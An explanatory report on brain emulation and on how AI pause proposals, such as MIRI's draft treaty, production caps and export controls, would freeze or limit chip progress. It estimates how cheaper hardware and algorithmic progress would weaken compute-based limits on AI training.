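# Brain emulation under a freeze on semiconductor progress

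## What is brain emulation, and what would it mean to freeze chip progress?

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain into a computer by scanning it in enough detail, working out how its parts behave, and running the result as a program. Nobody has done this for any animal, though researchers have pieces of it working for worms and flies. A freeze on chip progress would stop computer chips from getting better or more numerous. Some people who want to pause the development of advanced AI also want this freeze, because cheap computing makes a pause hard to maintain. Some advocates of a pause hope it would leave time to build emulations, which would themselves need chips to run.

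### Copying a brain, or copying what it does

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A *simulation* matches what a system does, given the same inputs and starting point, by whatever internal process. An *emulation* also reproduces the internal causes of what the system does, at a chosen level of biological detail.

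Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up an answer, because a diary holds far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or find that it was missing.

It is easy to make a simulated animal behave realistically without emulating its brain. Tuthill (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, describes how a group at the University of Washington connected a roundworm's wiring to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's nerve signals into leg movements. The simulated animal walked very like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the walking can't have come from the worm's wiring, and the group calls the result biologically meaningless. Videos of a "fly brain"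 playing computer games, which spread in September 2026, had a similar problem. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demos had no full loop from sensing to acting. The Beat Saber demo had overlearned a single track and made little use of its visual input.

There is no official list of what a brain emulation must include. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, asks for a wiring diagram, some of the cells that aren't neurons, chemical signals such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. No existing model has all of these. Zanichelli and colleagues add that an emulation must include at least 90% of the brain's neurons to count as "whole".

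The "chosen level of detail" in the definition differs between models. A model can treat each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires, divide it into compartments with their own electrical behaviour, or go down towards single molecules. Nobody knows how much detail is enough. The choice largely determines how much computing an emulation needs, which is why estimates for a human brain vary so widely.

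### Scanning, learning the rules, running

Scanning means mapping the brain's physical structure. Researchers fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, photograph them, and use AI to trace each neuron from one slice to the next. People then correct the mistakes. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced the largest map so far by number of neurons in *A connectomics milestone*. It covers the central nervous system of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Making the map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

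As Mineault explains, a wiring diagram gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. Learning how the neurons behave therefore takes recordings from living animals, and preferably experiments that switch neurons on or off and measure the effects. An emulation also needs rules for how connections change with experience, because without them it couldn't form new long-term memories.

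Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will stay extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They suggest learning in small animals how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then using that knowledge to predict the behaviour of larger brains from their scans. Some evidence supports this approach. In one part of the mouse cortex, the size of a synapse (the junction between two neurons) reliably predicts its strength.

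Running the model means stepping its equations forward in time, with a real or simulated body to supply sensations and carry out movements. Most discussion of computing concerns this task, but tracing neurons and fitting the model's settings to the recordings also take computing. Zanichelli and colleagues think fitting could require a lot of it, but they give no estimate because good benchmarks are lacking. A chip freeze might therefore slow the work well before anyone had a finished model to run.

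Brain emulation has progressed further for small brains than for large ones. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 300 neurons, since 1986. Simulated worms can now crawl, but the best recordings capture only about half of the worm's neurons at once. Models of the fruit fly span the whole brain and reproduce some feeding and grooming behaviour. The larval zebrafish, with about 100,000 neurons, should soon have a fully corrected wiring map. In the mouse, which has 70 million neurons, the largest dense map covers a cubic millimetre of cortex, and models cover only regions of the brain. A 2024 feasibility test of human brain simulation at Fudan University ran 86 billion very simple neurons at 1/120 of natural speed, with wiring guessed from an MRI scan. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience centre in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full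 fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years and a human one in perhaps a few decades. Schons thinks the main difficulty at present is getting the biological data, which suggests that a chip freeze might not slow work on small brains much.

### What a chip offers

The Nvidia H100, the chip behind much of the AI boom of 2023 and 2024, serves as an example here. Newer chips outperform it, but people still use it as a reference point.

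A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these a chip can do per second. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 at 16-bit precision, meaning that each number takes up 16 binary digits. That figure assumes a shortcut for data with many zeros. Without the shortcut, the figure is about 990 trillion, and it applies only to multiplying large grids of numbers, the main operation in AI. For general arithmetic at 32 bits, the chip can do 67 trillion FLOP/s. Comparisons between a brain and an H100 therefore need to specify which figure they use.

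Memory capacity is how much data the chip can hold for quick access. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, a fast type packaged with the processor. Memory bandwidth is how quickly data moves between the memory and the processor, which on the H100 is 3.35 terabytes per second. At that rate, the chip needs about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once, and it could do nearly 300 16-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A program that does fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle some of the time. Large brain models tend to fall below this threshold, and Schons expects that chips running a human-scale model would spend most of their time moving data.

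A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Newer nodes fit more transistors (tiny switches) into the same area or reduce the energy needed for the same work. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 billion transistors and is made on a node called 4N, according to NVIDIA (2024). Nvidia designs the chip, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes it in a chip factory, or fab. A freeze could therefore apply to designs, nodes, factories, or all three.

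Price-performance is the computing capacity that a fixed sum of money buys. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. At that pace, price-performance doubles every 1.7 years. It rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Blackwell. The price of the older H100 fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Most of the improvement therefore came from new generations of chips, which a freeze on technology would rule out.

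To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* sets out the usual method, which compares the number of 8-bit operations each chip can theoretically do. The world had acquired more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The unit doesn't account for memory, so it may be a poor guide to how much brain emulation a set of chips could run.

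### Four things a freeze could mean

"Freezing hardware" can stand for quite different policies:

- A *technology freeze* lets factories go on making chips, but not with better manufacturing or designs than today's.
- A *production cap* limits how many advanced chips they make each year, usally to about the number needed for replacements.
- A *production halt* bans new advanced AI chips altogether.
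- *Removal* takes existing chips out of use, by destroying them or locking them away.

Suppose a small country has 1,000 H100s and a factory that makes 300 more each year. Both numbers are invented. The starting price of $26,000 per chip comes from Epoch AI. Each year 9% of the working chips fail, the rate Meta found in a study of its own AI model, as SpaceDaily reported. To get prices under a freeze, suppose also that buyers value the whole stock at $26 million however many chips it contains, so each chip costs more when there are fewer. The table is calculated from these assumptions, except the price without a freeze, which extends Epoch AI's 49% trend.

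| Policy | Working chips after ten years | Price of one H100's worth of computing |
|---|---|---|
| No freeze, same yearly spending on new chips | about 42,000 H100-equivalents | about $480 |
| Technology freeze | about 2,400 | about $11,000 |
| Production cap (90 replacements a year) | 1,000 | $26,000 |
| Production halt | about 390 | about $67,000 |
| Production halt, after removing half the chips | about 195 | about $134,000 |

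The first row is the least certain. Epoch AI estimates the yearly gain at 36% to 66%, which puts the price after ten years between about $160 and about $1,200. Even the top of that range is far below the prices in the other rows.

A technology freeze slows the fall in price but doesn't stop it. The factory makes chips faster than they fail, so the stock keeps growing. The price of $11,000 is at least plausible. If the H100's price kept falling as it did between late 2023 and late 2025, by about 18% over two years after inflation, it would reach roughly $9,600 in a decade. It might not get that low, since no company sells below cost for long. Buyers could also gain a good deal without any new invention. Google's TPU v6e chip delivers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold in late 2025, though part of that gap is an artefact of Epoch AI counting Google's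 chips at what Google pays to have them made. A pure technology freeze also wouldn't prevent anyone from building a second factory.

Under a production cap, nobody can build that second factory. If demand for computing doubled under a technology freeze, factories could expand to meet it, but under a cap the number of chips would stay at 1,000 and the price would double to $52,000.

How quickly a stock of chips shrinks under a production halt depends on how long chips last, which is disputed. *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* (2025) includes an estimate that AI chips physically survive five to ten years. If so, the table's figure of 390 survivors may be far too high, because it assumes that old chips fail no faster than new ones. The same article puts the failure rate of ordinary processors at about 5% a year and attributes AI chips' shorter lives to heat and strain. At 5%, about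 600 of the 1,000 chips would still work after ten years, so running AI chips more gently might help them last. Owners would certainly have more reason to look after them. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that data centers can find it uneconomical to run working chips once newer ones do much more with the same electricity, but under a freeze there would be no newer ones.

Destroying chips does little by itself. If the country destroyed 500 of its chips but left the factory running, it would have about 2,200 after ten years, hardly fewer than under a technology freeze alone. If it also halted production, the loss would be permanent, as in the last row.

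The scarcer and more expensive computing stays, the easier it is to maintain a pause on AI. But emulating a human brain may require plentiful computing at prices a research field can afford.

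## Which pause proposals would stop chips from improving?

Most proposals to pause AI would leave chip factories running. They would limit how much computing anyone may use to train a new AI and track where chips are. Only some would also stop chips from improving or limit how many are made, and they mostly treat this as an option or a later step. The main exception is the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty that would restrict research into better AI chips from the start. No government has imposed a freeze on chip improvement.

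### A treaty that would freeze chip technology

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to delay superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades. The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe if anyone built it with today's methods. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model.

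Article V deals with chips that already exist. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared site open to inspectors. The threshold fits the limits on training. At half their theoretical 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to do 10^22 FLOP, the level at which a training run would need approval, and about two years to do 10^24, the level at which it would be banned. Owners would keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them into a larger data center and use them remotely.

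These measures would affect emulation even though they wouldn't freeze chip progress. Scher and colleagues count computing capacity whatever its purpose, so a machine built to run brain models would also need inspection if its chips could run AI. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage parts without permission. If production ever stopped, that rule would make it harder to repair old machines with parts from broken ones.

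Under Article VI, inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and would monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory as well as processors. Production would halt only at factories where tracking wasn't feasible or hadn't begun, and could resume once tracking worked. The treaty's Executive Council, which would start with just the United States and China, could also cap the world's yearly output, leaving room for "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications". The cap would be meant to stop a country from building up spare factories, then leaving the treaty and racing ahead. Since the Council acts by consensus, either country could block a cap.

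MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, leaves out the cap and describes factories as subject to monitoring "or else shut down", which can make a halt sound more likely than it is in the full draft.

The technology freeze is in Article VIII, which lists the kinds of research the treaty would restrict. Most of the list concerns software, but it also includes "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components" and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues argue that these advances could make inspection harder. A secret data center is easier to hide if its chips use less electricity, and new manufacturing methods might let someone make chips outside the few factories that inspectors can watch.

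How strict this freeze would be isn't settled. The treaty's technical body would sort restricted research into "banned" and "controlled", and controlled research could continue under monitoring. But in their notes, Scher and colleagues mention a ban on designing better AI chips, so they seem to expect that research to be classed as banned.

The freeze might also reach well beyond AI chips. Scher and colleagues point out that some of the manufacturing processes used for AI chips also produce smartphone chips. Finished AI chips are easy to identify because they carry a lot of high-bandwidth memory and have special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, but manufacturing research is harder to separate. A new process node for phones would probably work for AI chips too, so regulators would have to hold it back or somehow keep AI chip designers from using it. If they held it back, emulation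 researchers couldn't count on ordinary processors to improve either.

Scher and colleagues still want one kind of new chip, with tamper-resistant monitoring built in, which they think would take two to five years to develop. These chips would not have to be faster than existing ones.

Article VII could make existing chips worse, which none of the four kinds of freeze would do. The technical body could slow the connections between chips, or limit the chips' FLOP/s or memory bandwidth, so that people could run old AI models but not train new ones. Large brain models already spend much of their time moving data, so without an exemption, a research group could keep all its chips and still lose much of its usable computing power. Where inspectors couldn't verify what chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off.

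Scher and colleagues also discuss harsher versions. If tracking chips and preventing smuggling proved infeasible, governments could ban all production of new AI chips, and could also destroy the existing ones. If the chips and their supply chain were both gone, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild them and develop dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues think inspections can work, so they don't find this longer delay clearly worth the loss of every AI chip. They therefore treat a production halt as a fallback, and its likelihood depends largely on how well inspections work.

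### What other proposals would do

Two essays from October 2023 describe something closer to a full freeze. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) writes that if everyone shared his view of the risks, the world would stop building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs, such as H100s, perhaps for decades. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, would include a moratorium on developing and producing some types of computing hardware. Both went on to defend responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies say in advance which dangerous abilities would make them stop, and neither was campaigning for a freeze.

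Both also worried about a pause that did not cover hardware, because AI might advance very fast once the pause ended. But Karnofsky thought an American moratorium on the largest training runs would probably be good even if it did not slow chip production. He said he had very low confidence in this.

A commenter on Karnofsky's essay objected that a hardware pause lasting more than ten years would effectively dismantle Nvidia and badly hurt TSMC, and that the public wouldn't support the job losses. Another replied that much depends on the details, since the same companies could sell new chips with built-in monitoring. The objection is much stronger against a production halt than against a technology freeze, under which Nvidia could keep selling today's chips.

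The industry's size is still a serious obstacle. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares it with the market for CFCs, the chemicals that governments agreed to phase out to protect the ozone layer. That market was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion. Comparing a market's size with a company's stock value exaggerates the difference, but it is large by any measure.

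PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants to stop the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can show that those systems are safe. As a long-term policy, it says governments should also consider limiting advances in hardware by restricting lithography (printing circuits onto silicon with light), chip design, and new approaches such as chips that compute with light. That would be a technology freeze, though PauseAI only asks governments to consider it. Its supply-chain plan, *Building the Pause Button*, is milder. Governments would locate AI chips and require firmware that stops a chip from working without a licence.

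*Keep the Future Human*, a proposal by Anthony Aguirre, also includes chip-level controls. A chip might connect only to other chips on an approved list, or run for a set amount of computing before needing new permission. A draft treaty for a global cap on training compute would restrict hardware even less. States would report where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips, but could make as many chips as they liked.

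*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest case for a production cap. Chip-producing countries would agree on quotas for high-performance chips and divide them among their manufacturers, who would need a licence to make more than a set number. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare these to the yearly quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs based on expected legitimate use. Governments could raise or lower the chip quotas as risks and demand changed.

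Under a quota on the number of chips, computing capacity can still grow because each chip can get faster. Suppose, for illustration, that a quota allows 1,000 chips a year and each year's chips are 30% faster than the last. After ten years, that year's 1,000 chips would have the capacity of about 13,800 of the original ones. To prevent this, governments could set the quota in H100-equivalents or refuse licences for faster designs. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose limiting the type of chip as well as the volume. They also suggest that memory bandwidth could be one criterion for which chips count as high-performance. A chip built specially for brain models would need a lot of memory bandwidth, so it might fall under the quota even if it did little arithmetic.

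Restrictions might eventually extend to home computers. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (*Astral Codex Ten*, 2026) describes a safeguard for consumer chips in the plan that *AI 2040* recommends. If production of consumer hardware looked likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might need to cap it with tradable permits, redesign the chips so that they can't train AI, or both. A redesigned chip might still be able to run a brain model, depending on what the designers disabled.

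The main pause proposal in the US Congress in 2026 is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes safeguards. It would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. The bill does not target chip factories, although chipmakers with fewer customers might spend less on developing better chips. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

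| Proposal | Would it stop better chips? | Would it limit the number of chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Yes, a technology freeze on AI chips | Optional production cap; halt where tracking fails |
| Christiano's ideal pause | Yes, for some hardware | Production halt for some hardware |
| Karnofsky's ideal pause | Not directly | Production halt for training hardware |
| PauseAI | Perhaps later | No |
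| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Possibly, through licences | Production cap |
| AI Futures Project, consumer chips only | Possible redesign | Possible production cap |
| Data center moratorium | No | No |

Only Christiano's ideal and MIRI's treaty would clearly stop chips from improving, and of the two only the treaty exists as a legal draft. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still write in the July 2026 version that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist.

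### Why a freeze looks possible

Very few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. According to PauseAI, each machine costs about $200 million and has a remote kill switch, mainly in case China invades Taiwan. The machines depend on mirrors and lenses from the German company Zeiss, which probably no other company could supply. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and a new factory for them costs $10–20 billion. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory.

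Scher and colleagues believe that only two or three plants run the process node used for most AI chips. In his talk, Scher estimated that about three factories worldwide make the main processors for AI chips, though he called this speculative. If he's right, inspectors could count almost every new AI chip by monitoring those factories.

This makes a production cap or halt fairly easy to check. Improvements in manufacturing would also be easy to slow, since newer nodes need better machines from ASML. Better designs are harder to prevent. Nvidia designs most AI chips, but AMD, Google and several smaller companies design them too, and their chips don't always need the newest factories. Groq, for example, used a 14-nanometre process that is several generations old. A design team also needs little more than offices and computers. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and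 intelligence agencies to find banned research, and Scher calls this one of the weak points of the plan. But a design is no use until a factory makes it, so inspectors who missed the research could still catch the new chip on the production line.

Scher and colleagues worry more about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Their proposed treaty would usually let members sell each other AI chips, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. An AI chip typically stays in use for only a few years, while a country that acquired a factory and then left the treaty could produce chips for many years.

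Not every country would have to join at first. In a later post, MIRI's governance team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud access could hold back countries that stayed out. This would become harder as more countries learned to make advanced chips, and China is already trying to.

### What export controls on China show

Export controls are the best evidence on how well governments can hold hardware back. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. As PauseAI describes, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC can't buy EUV machines and now faces limits on older ones. SMIC has still improved, and makes 7-nanometre chips with the older machines. A June 2024 report found that it could make 5-nanometre chips too, but many of its chips come out faulty. SMEE, the Chinese company trying to replace ASML, was still at 28 nanometres.

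So far, the result is a large gap in computing capacity between China and the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less computing per unit of electricity. The controls don't account for the whole gap, since China's chip industry was behind before they began, and a comparison of two sites doesn't measure the gap between the countries as a whole. Still, China is rich and has strong reasons to catch up but hasn't done so, which suggests that the bottlenecks are real.

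Controls on finished chips have leaked more. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports a bill to make chips report their location, cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips worth $5–7 billion reached China illegally in 2024. If each matched an H100, they would make up less than 1% of the 15 million H100-equivalents the world had acquired by January 2026, but they would be enough to build 8,750 clusters just large enough to require inspection under MIRI's treaty. Even a leak this small relative to the world's total could supply a dangerous secret project.

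Smuggling does little damage to a technology freeze, because a smuggled H100 is no better than a legal one. A country that builds its own chip industry is a much greater threat, and the controls may have given China more reason to build one. In testimony to the US Congress, Chan (2026) describes a Chinese effort that covers everything from chips to finished AI applications.

The US government has used export controls to keep American companies ahead, and has never tried the hardest part of a freeze, which is stopping those companies from improving their chips. Its policy has shifted repeatedly. When the Trump administration dropped the Biden administration's worldwide rules on chip exports in May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that largely removing controls on countries other than China would let large-scale smuggling continue. In 2026 the government withdrew another planned chip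 rule and, according to Fudan University, launched a programme to promote exports of American AI technology.

China would have its own objection to a technology freeze. MIRI's draft restricts "advancements" in making AI chips, which could mean advances beyond the world's best or beyond what each country can already do. If it means the world's best, SMIC could keep improving until it matched TSMC, and the world's supply of computing would keep growing. If it means each country's current level, China would have to accept its present disadvantage for as long as the treaty lasted. Chan reports that Chinese policymakers care less about building human-level AI than about using AI throughout the economy. If so, they might give up giant training runs more readily than better chips.

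## Why does cheaper computing threaten a pause on AI?

A pause on AI training is easiest to enforce while a forbidden run needs a building full of expensive chips, because few groups can afford such a building and inspectors can find it. As computing gets cheaper, more people can afford the run, and the hardware becomes easier to hide. A chip freeze would slow or stop this. But AI researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing, and in recent years their work has probably weakened such limits faster than better chips have.

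### What happens to a $500,000 cluster

MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000, uninspected. Running at half its theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would need about two years to do the banned 10^24 FLOP. Its owner could break the ban, but would have to keep the run secret for those two years.

Someone with more money could split the run between sites. Fifty such clusters could finish in about two weeks if they worked together without losses, although slow connections between them would make the run take longer. Their chips would cost $25 million today. If price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, the rate that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave in November 2026, the chips for fifty equally powerful clusters would cost about $460,000 in ten years, and the clusters would be just as hard to find. Scher and colleagues think inspectors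 could find data centers with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They aren't sure about 1,000 chips, and think clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

The table shows what 16 H100s' worth of computing would cost, calculated from the $500,000 price.

| Policy from 2025 | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No freeze | about $9,300 | about $170 |
| Technology freeze | about $185,000 | about $100,000 |
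| Production cap, with steady demand | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The first row extends Epoch AI's central estimate. At the slow end of its range, the price would be $23,000 after ten years and $1,100 after twenty. At the fast end, it would be $3,100 after ten years and $20 after twenty. Twenty years is a long way to extend a trend measured over three, but a comparison over a longer period gives about the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, does about 37 times as much computing per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, an improvement of about 49% a year.

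The second row assumes that the H100's price keeps falling as it did from late 2023 to late 2025, until it reaches the cost of making the chip. A real freeze would start from the best chips on sale. In late 2025 the GB300 gave 2.3 times as much computing per dollar as the H100, so the price of computing under a freeze would probably start lower than in the table.

If 16 H100s' worth of computing cost $170, many home computers would exceed the treaty's limit. Governments would then have to inspect people's homes or raise the limit. If they raised it tenfold, a cluster just below the new limit could do the banned run in about ten weeks.

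The treaty's training limit is deliberately cautious, so we also estimate the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run, a hundred times the limit. Kaplan (2026) discloses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than this to train. Finishing the run in 100 days would take about 11,700 H100s, costing roughly $365 million. Without a freeze, that would fall to about $7 million after ten years and $125,000 after twenty. Under a technology freeze, it would fall to about $135 million and then $73 million. Many rich individuals could pay $7 million, but $135 million would limit the field mostly to states and large companies.

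### Why chips get cheaper

New generations of chips combine better process nodes with better designs, and the designs may matter more than people usually assume. TSMC makes the B200, one of the Blackwell chips behind the recent jump in price-performance, on a process called 4NP, a refinement of the 4N process it uses for the H100. Much of the gain came from putting two large processors in one package, with more and faster memory. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the processors at less than 15% of the chip's production cost, which implies that the second one costs Nvidia under $500 before packaging. A freeze on process nodes alone might not have prevented Blackwell.

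Making more chips also lowers the cost of each one, partly because factories learn to produce fewer faulty ones. Epoch AI estimates that about 60% of the processors made for the B200 work. Raising that to 90% would cut the cost of each working processor by a third, but the cost of the whole chip by less than 5%. TSMC could also lower its prices once it had paid off its factories. It charges an estimated $17,000 for each wafer, the silicon disc from which it cuts the processors. Halving that price would cut the B200's cost by at most about 7%.

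Cheaper memory would save more, because memory accounts for about $2,900 of the B200's $6,400 production cost. Epoch AI finds that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. If a freeze covered only processors and memory companies kept improving their products, AI chips could still get considerably better.

The largest saving available without new technology would come from cutting Nvidia's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of the B200's price is gross margin, the part left after production costs. If competition removed all of it, the price would fall to a fifth, which is as much as four years of the current trend would bring. This could happen only once, and the estimate probably overstates what buyers could save, since Nvidia pays for research and software out of its margin and earns less on complete systems. Nvidia's company-wide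 gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). A technology freeze might itself lower Nvidia's margins, because competitors could catch up once its chips stopped improving.

| Cause of cheaper computing | Technology freeze | Production cap | Production halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better process nodes | Stops it | Stops it if the cap counts capacity rather than chips | Stops it |
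| Better designs | Stops it | Stops it if the cap counts capacity rather than chips | Stops it |
| Larger volume | Doesn't stop it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Paid-off factories | Doesn't stop it | Lowers costs, but scarcity keeps prices up | Stops it |
| Thinner margins | Doesn't stop it | Mostly stops it, since sellers of scarce chips can charge more | Stops it |

Scarcity can outweigh all five causes even without a freeze. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen 40% as demand for AI outran supply. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a report from China of an H200 system that was bought for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 and, more than a year later, was valued at 3 million yuan. The report attributed the increase to rising component costs, especially memory. Under a production cap, shortages like this could last as long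 as the cap did.

### Algorithms improve faster than chips

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the computing needed to train an AI to a fixed level of ability. Scher and colleagues use a rate of threefold a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others. At that rate, a training run that needs 16 H100 chips today would need only one after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues conclude that, without limits on research, any inspection system that isn't draconian would last only a few years.

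Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure. They put the results of 38 benchmarks on one scale of ability. To find out how much computing alone raises a model's score, they compared models within three generations of Meta's LLaMA, since each generation used one training recipe at several sizes. They then credited algorithms with the progress that extra computing couldn't explain. Their central estimate is sixfold a year, but the range runs from no progress to fiftyfold. The LLaMA 3.1 generation implied about twentyfold, a result they trust less than the four- or fivefold implied by the other two.

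Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. After adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed about threefold a year to algorithms, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes. The same post quotes a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

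These gains multiply, so they are easiest to compare in doublings. Hardware price-performance doubles about 0.58 times a year. Threefold algorithmic progress a year adds 1.58 doublings, which makes hardware's share of the combined rate about 27%. Sixfold progress adds 2.58, which lowers hardware's share to about 18%.

Kaplan's account also supports this, though it doesn't give a yearly rate. He writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years, but he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss capable models. Anthropic called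 that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California AI law, and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026.

Some people see this as bad news for any agreement based on counting compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be dangerous, or may be already. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its 2026 models, so the strongest could have used more compute. The correction is fair, but it offers little reassurance if last year's strongest models were already dangerous enough to worry about.

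The next table shows how little a chip freeze achieves if algorithms keep improving. It gives the years until the chips for a 100-day run matching today's 10^26 FLOP would cost $500,000 instead of $365 million. The second row holds chip prices fixed for simplicity.

| | Threefold algorithmic progress | Sixfold algorithmic progress | No algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips keep improving | 4.4 years | 3.0 years | 16.5 years |
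| Chip prices stay fixed | 6.0 years | 3.7 years | Never |

On its own, the freeze gains about a year and a half in the first column and eight months in the second, which is not much for a policy that would upend one of the world's largest industries.

A freeze might do better than this for two reasons. The first is that the usual estimates may exaggerate how much a small, secret project would gain from better algorithms. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many inventions help large training runs much more than small ones. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is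 about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. At that rate, hardware's share would be nearly 40%. But their runs were 100,000 times smaller than the treaty's limit, so that yearly gain may be too low for a serious attempt to break it.

The other reason is that algorithmic progress needs chips, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In that model, halving research compute while keeping the same staff would slow progress by about 27%. Tadepalli concludes that more research compute explains much of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research, which favours rules that restrict it. The exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact equation. A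 technology freeze wouldn't restrict research compute directly, since companies could still buy more of today's chips. A production cap would limit the total supply of chips, although AI companies might still outbid everyone else for them.

### If governments also restrict AI research

Supporters of a chip freeze can accept all of this. MIRI's treaty would restrict research into AI algorithms as well as chips, and if the research limits worked, better hardware would become the main threat to the pause. The limits wouldn't have to stop algorithmic progress entirely. If algorithms would otherwise improve threefold a year, governments would need to slow that progress by about 64% before hardware mattered more. At sixfold a year, they would need to slow it by about 78%.

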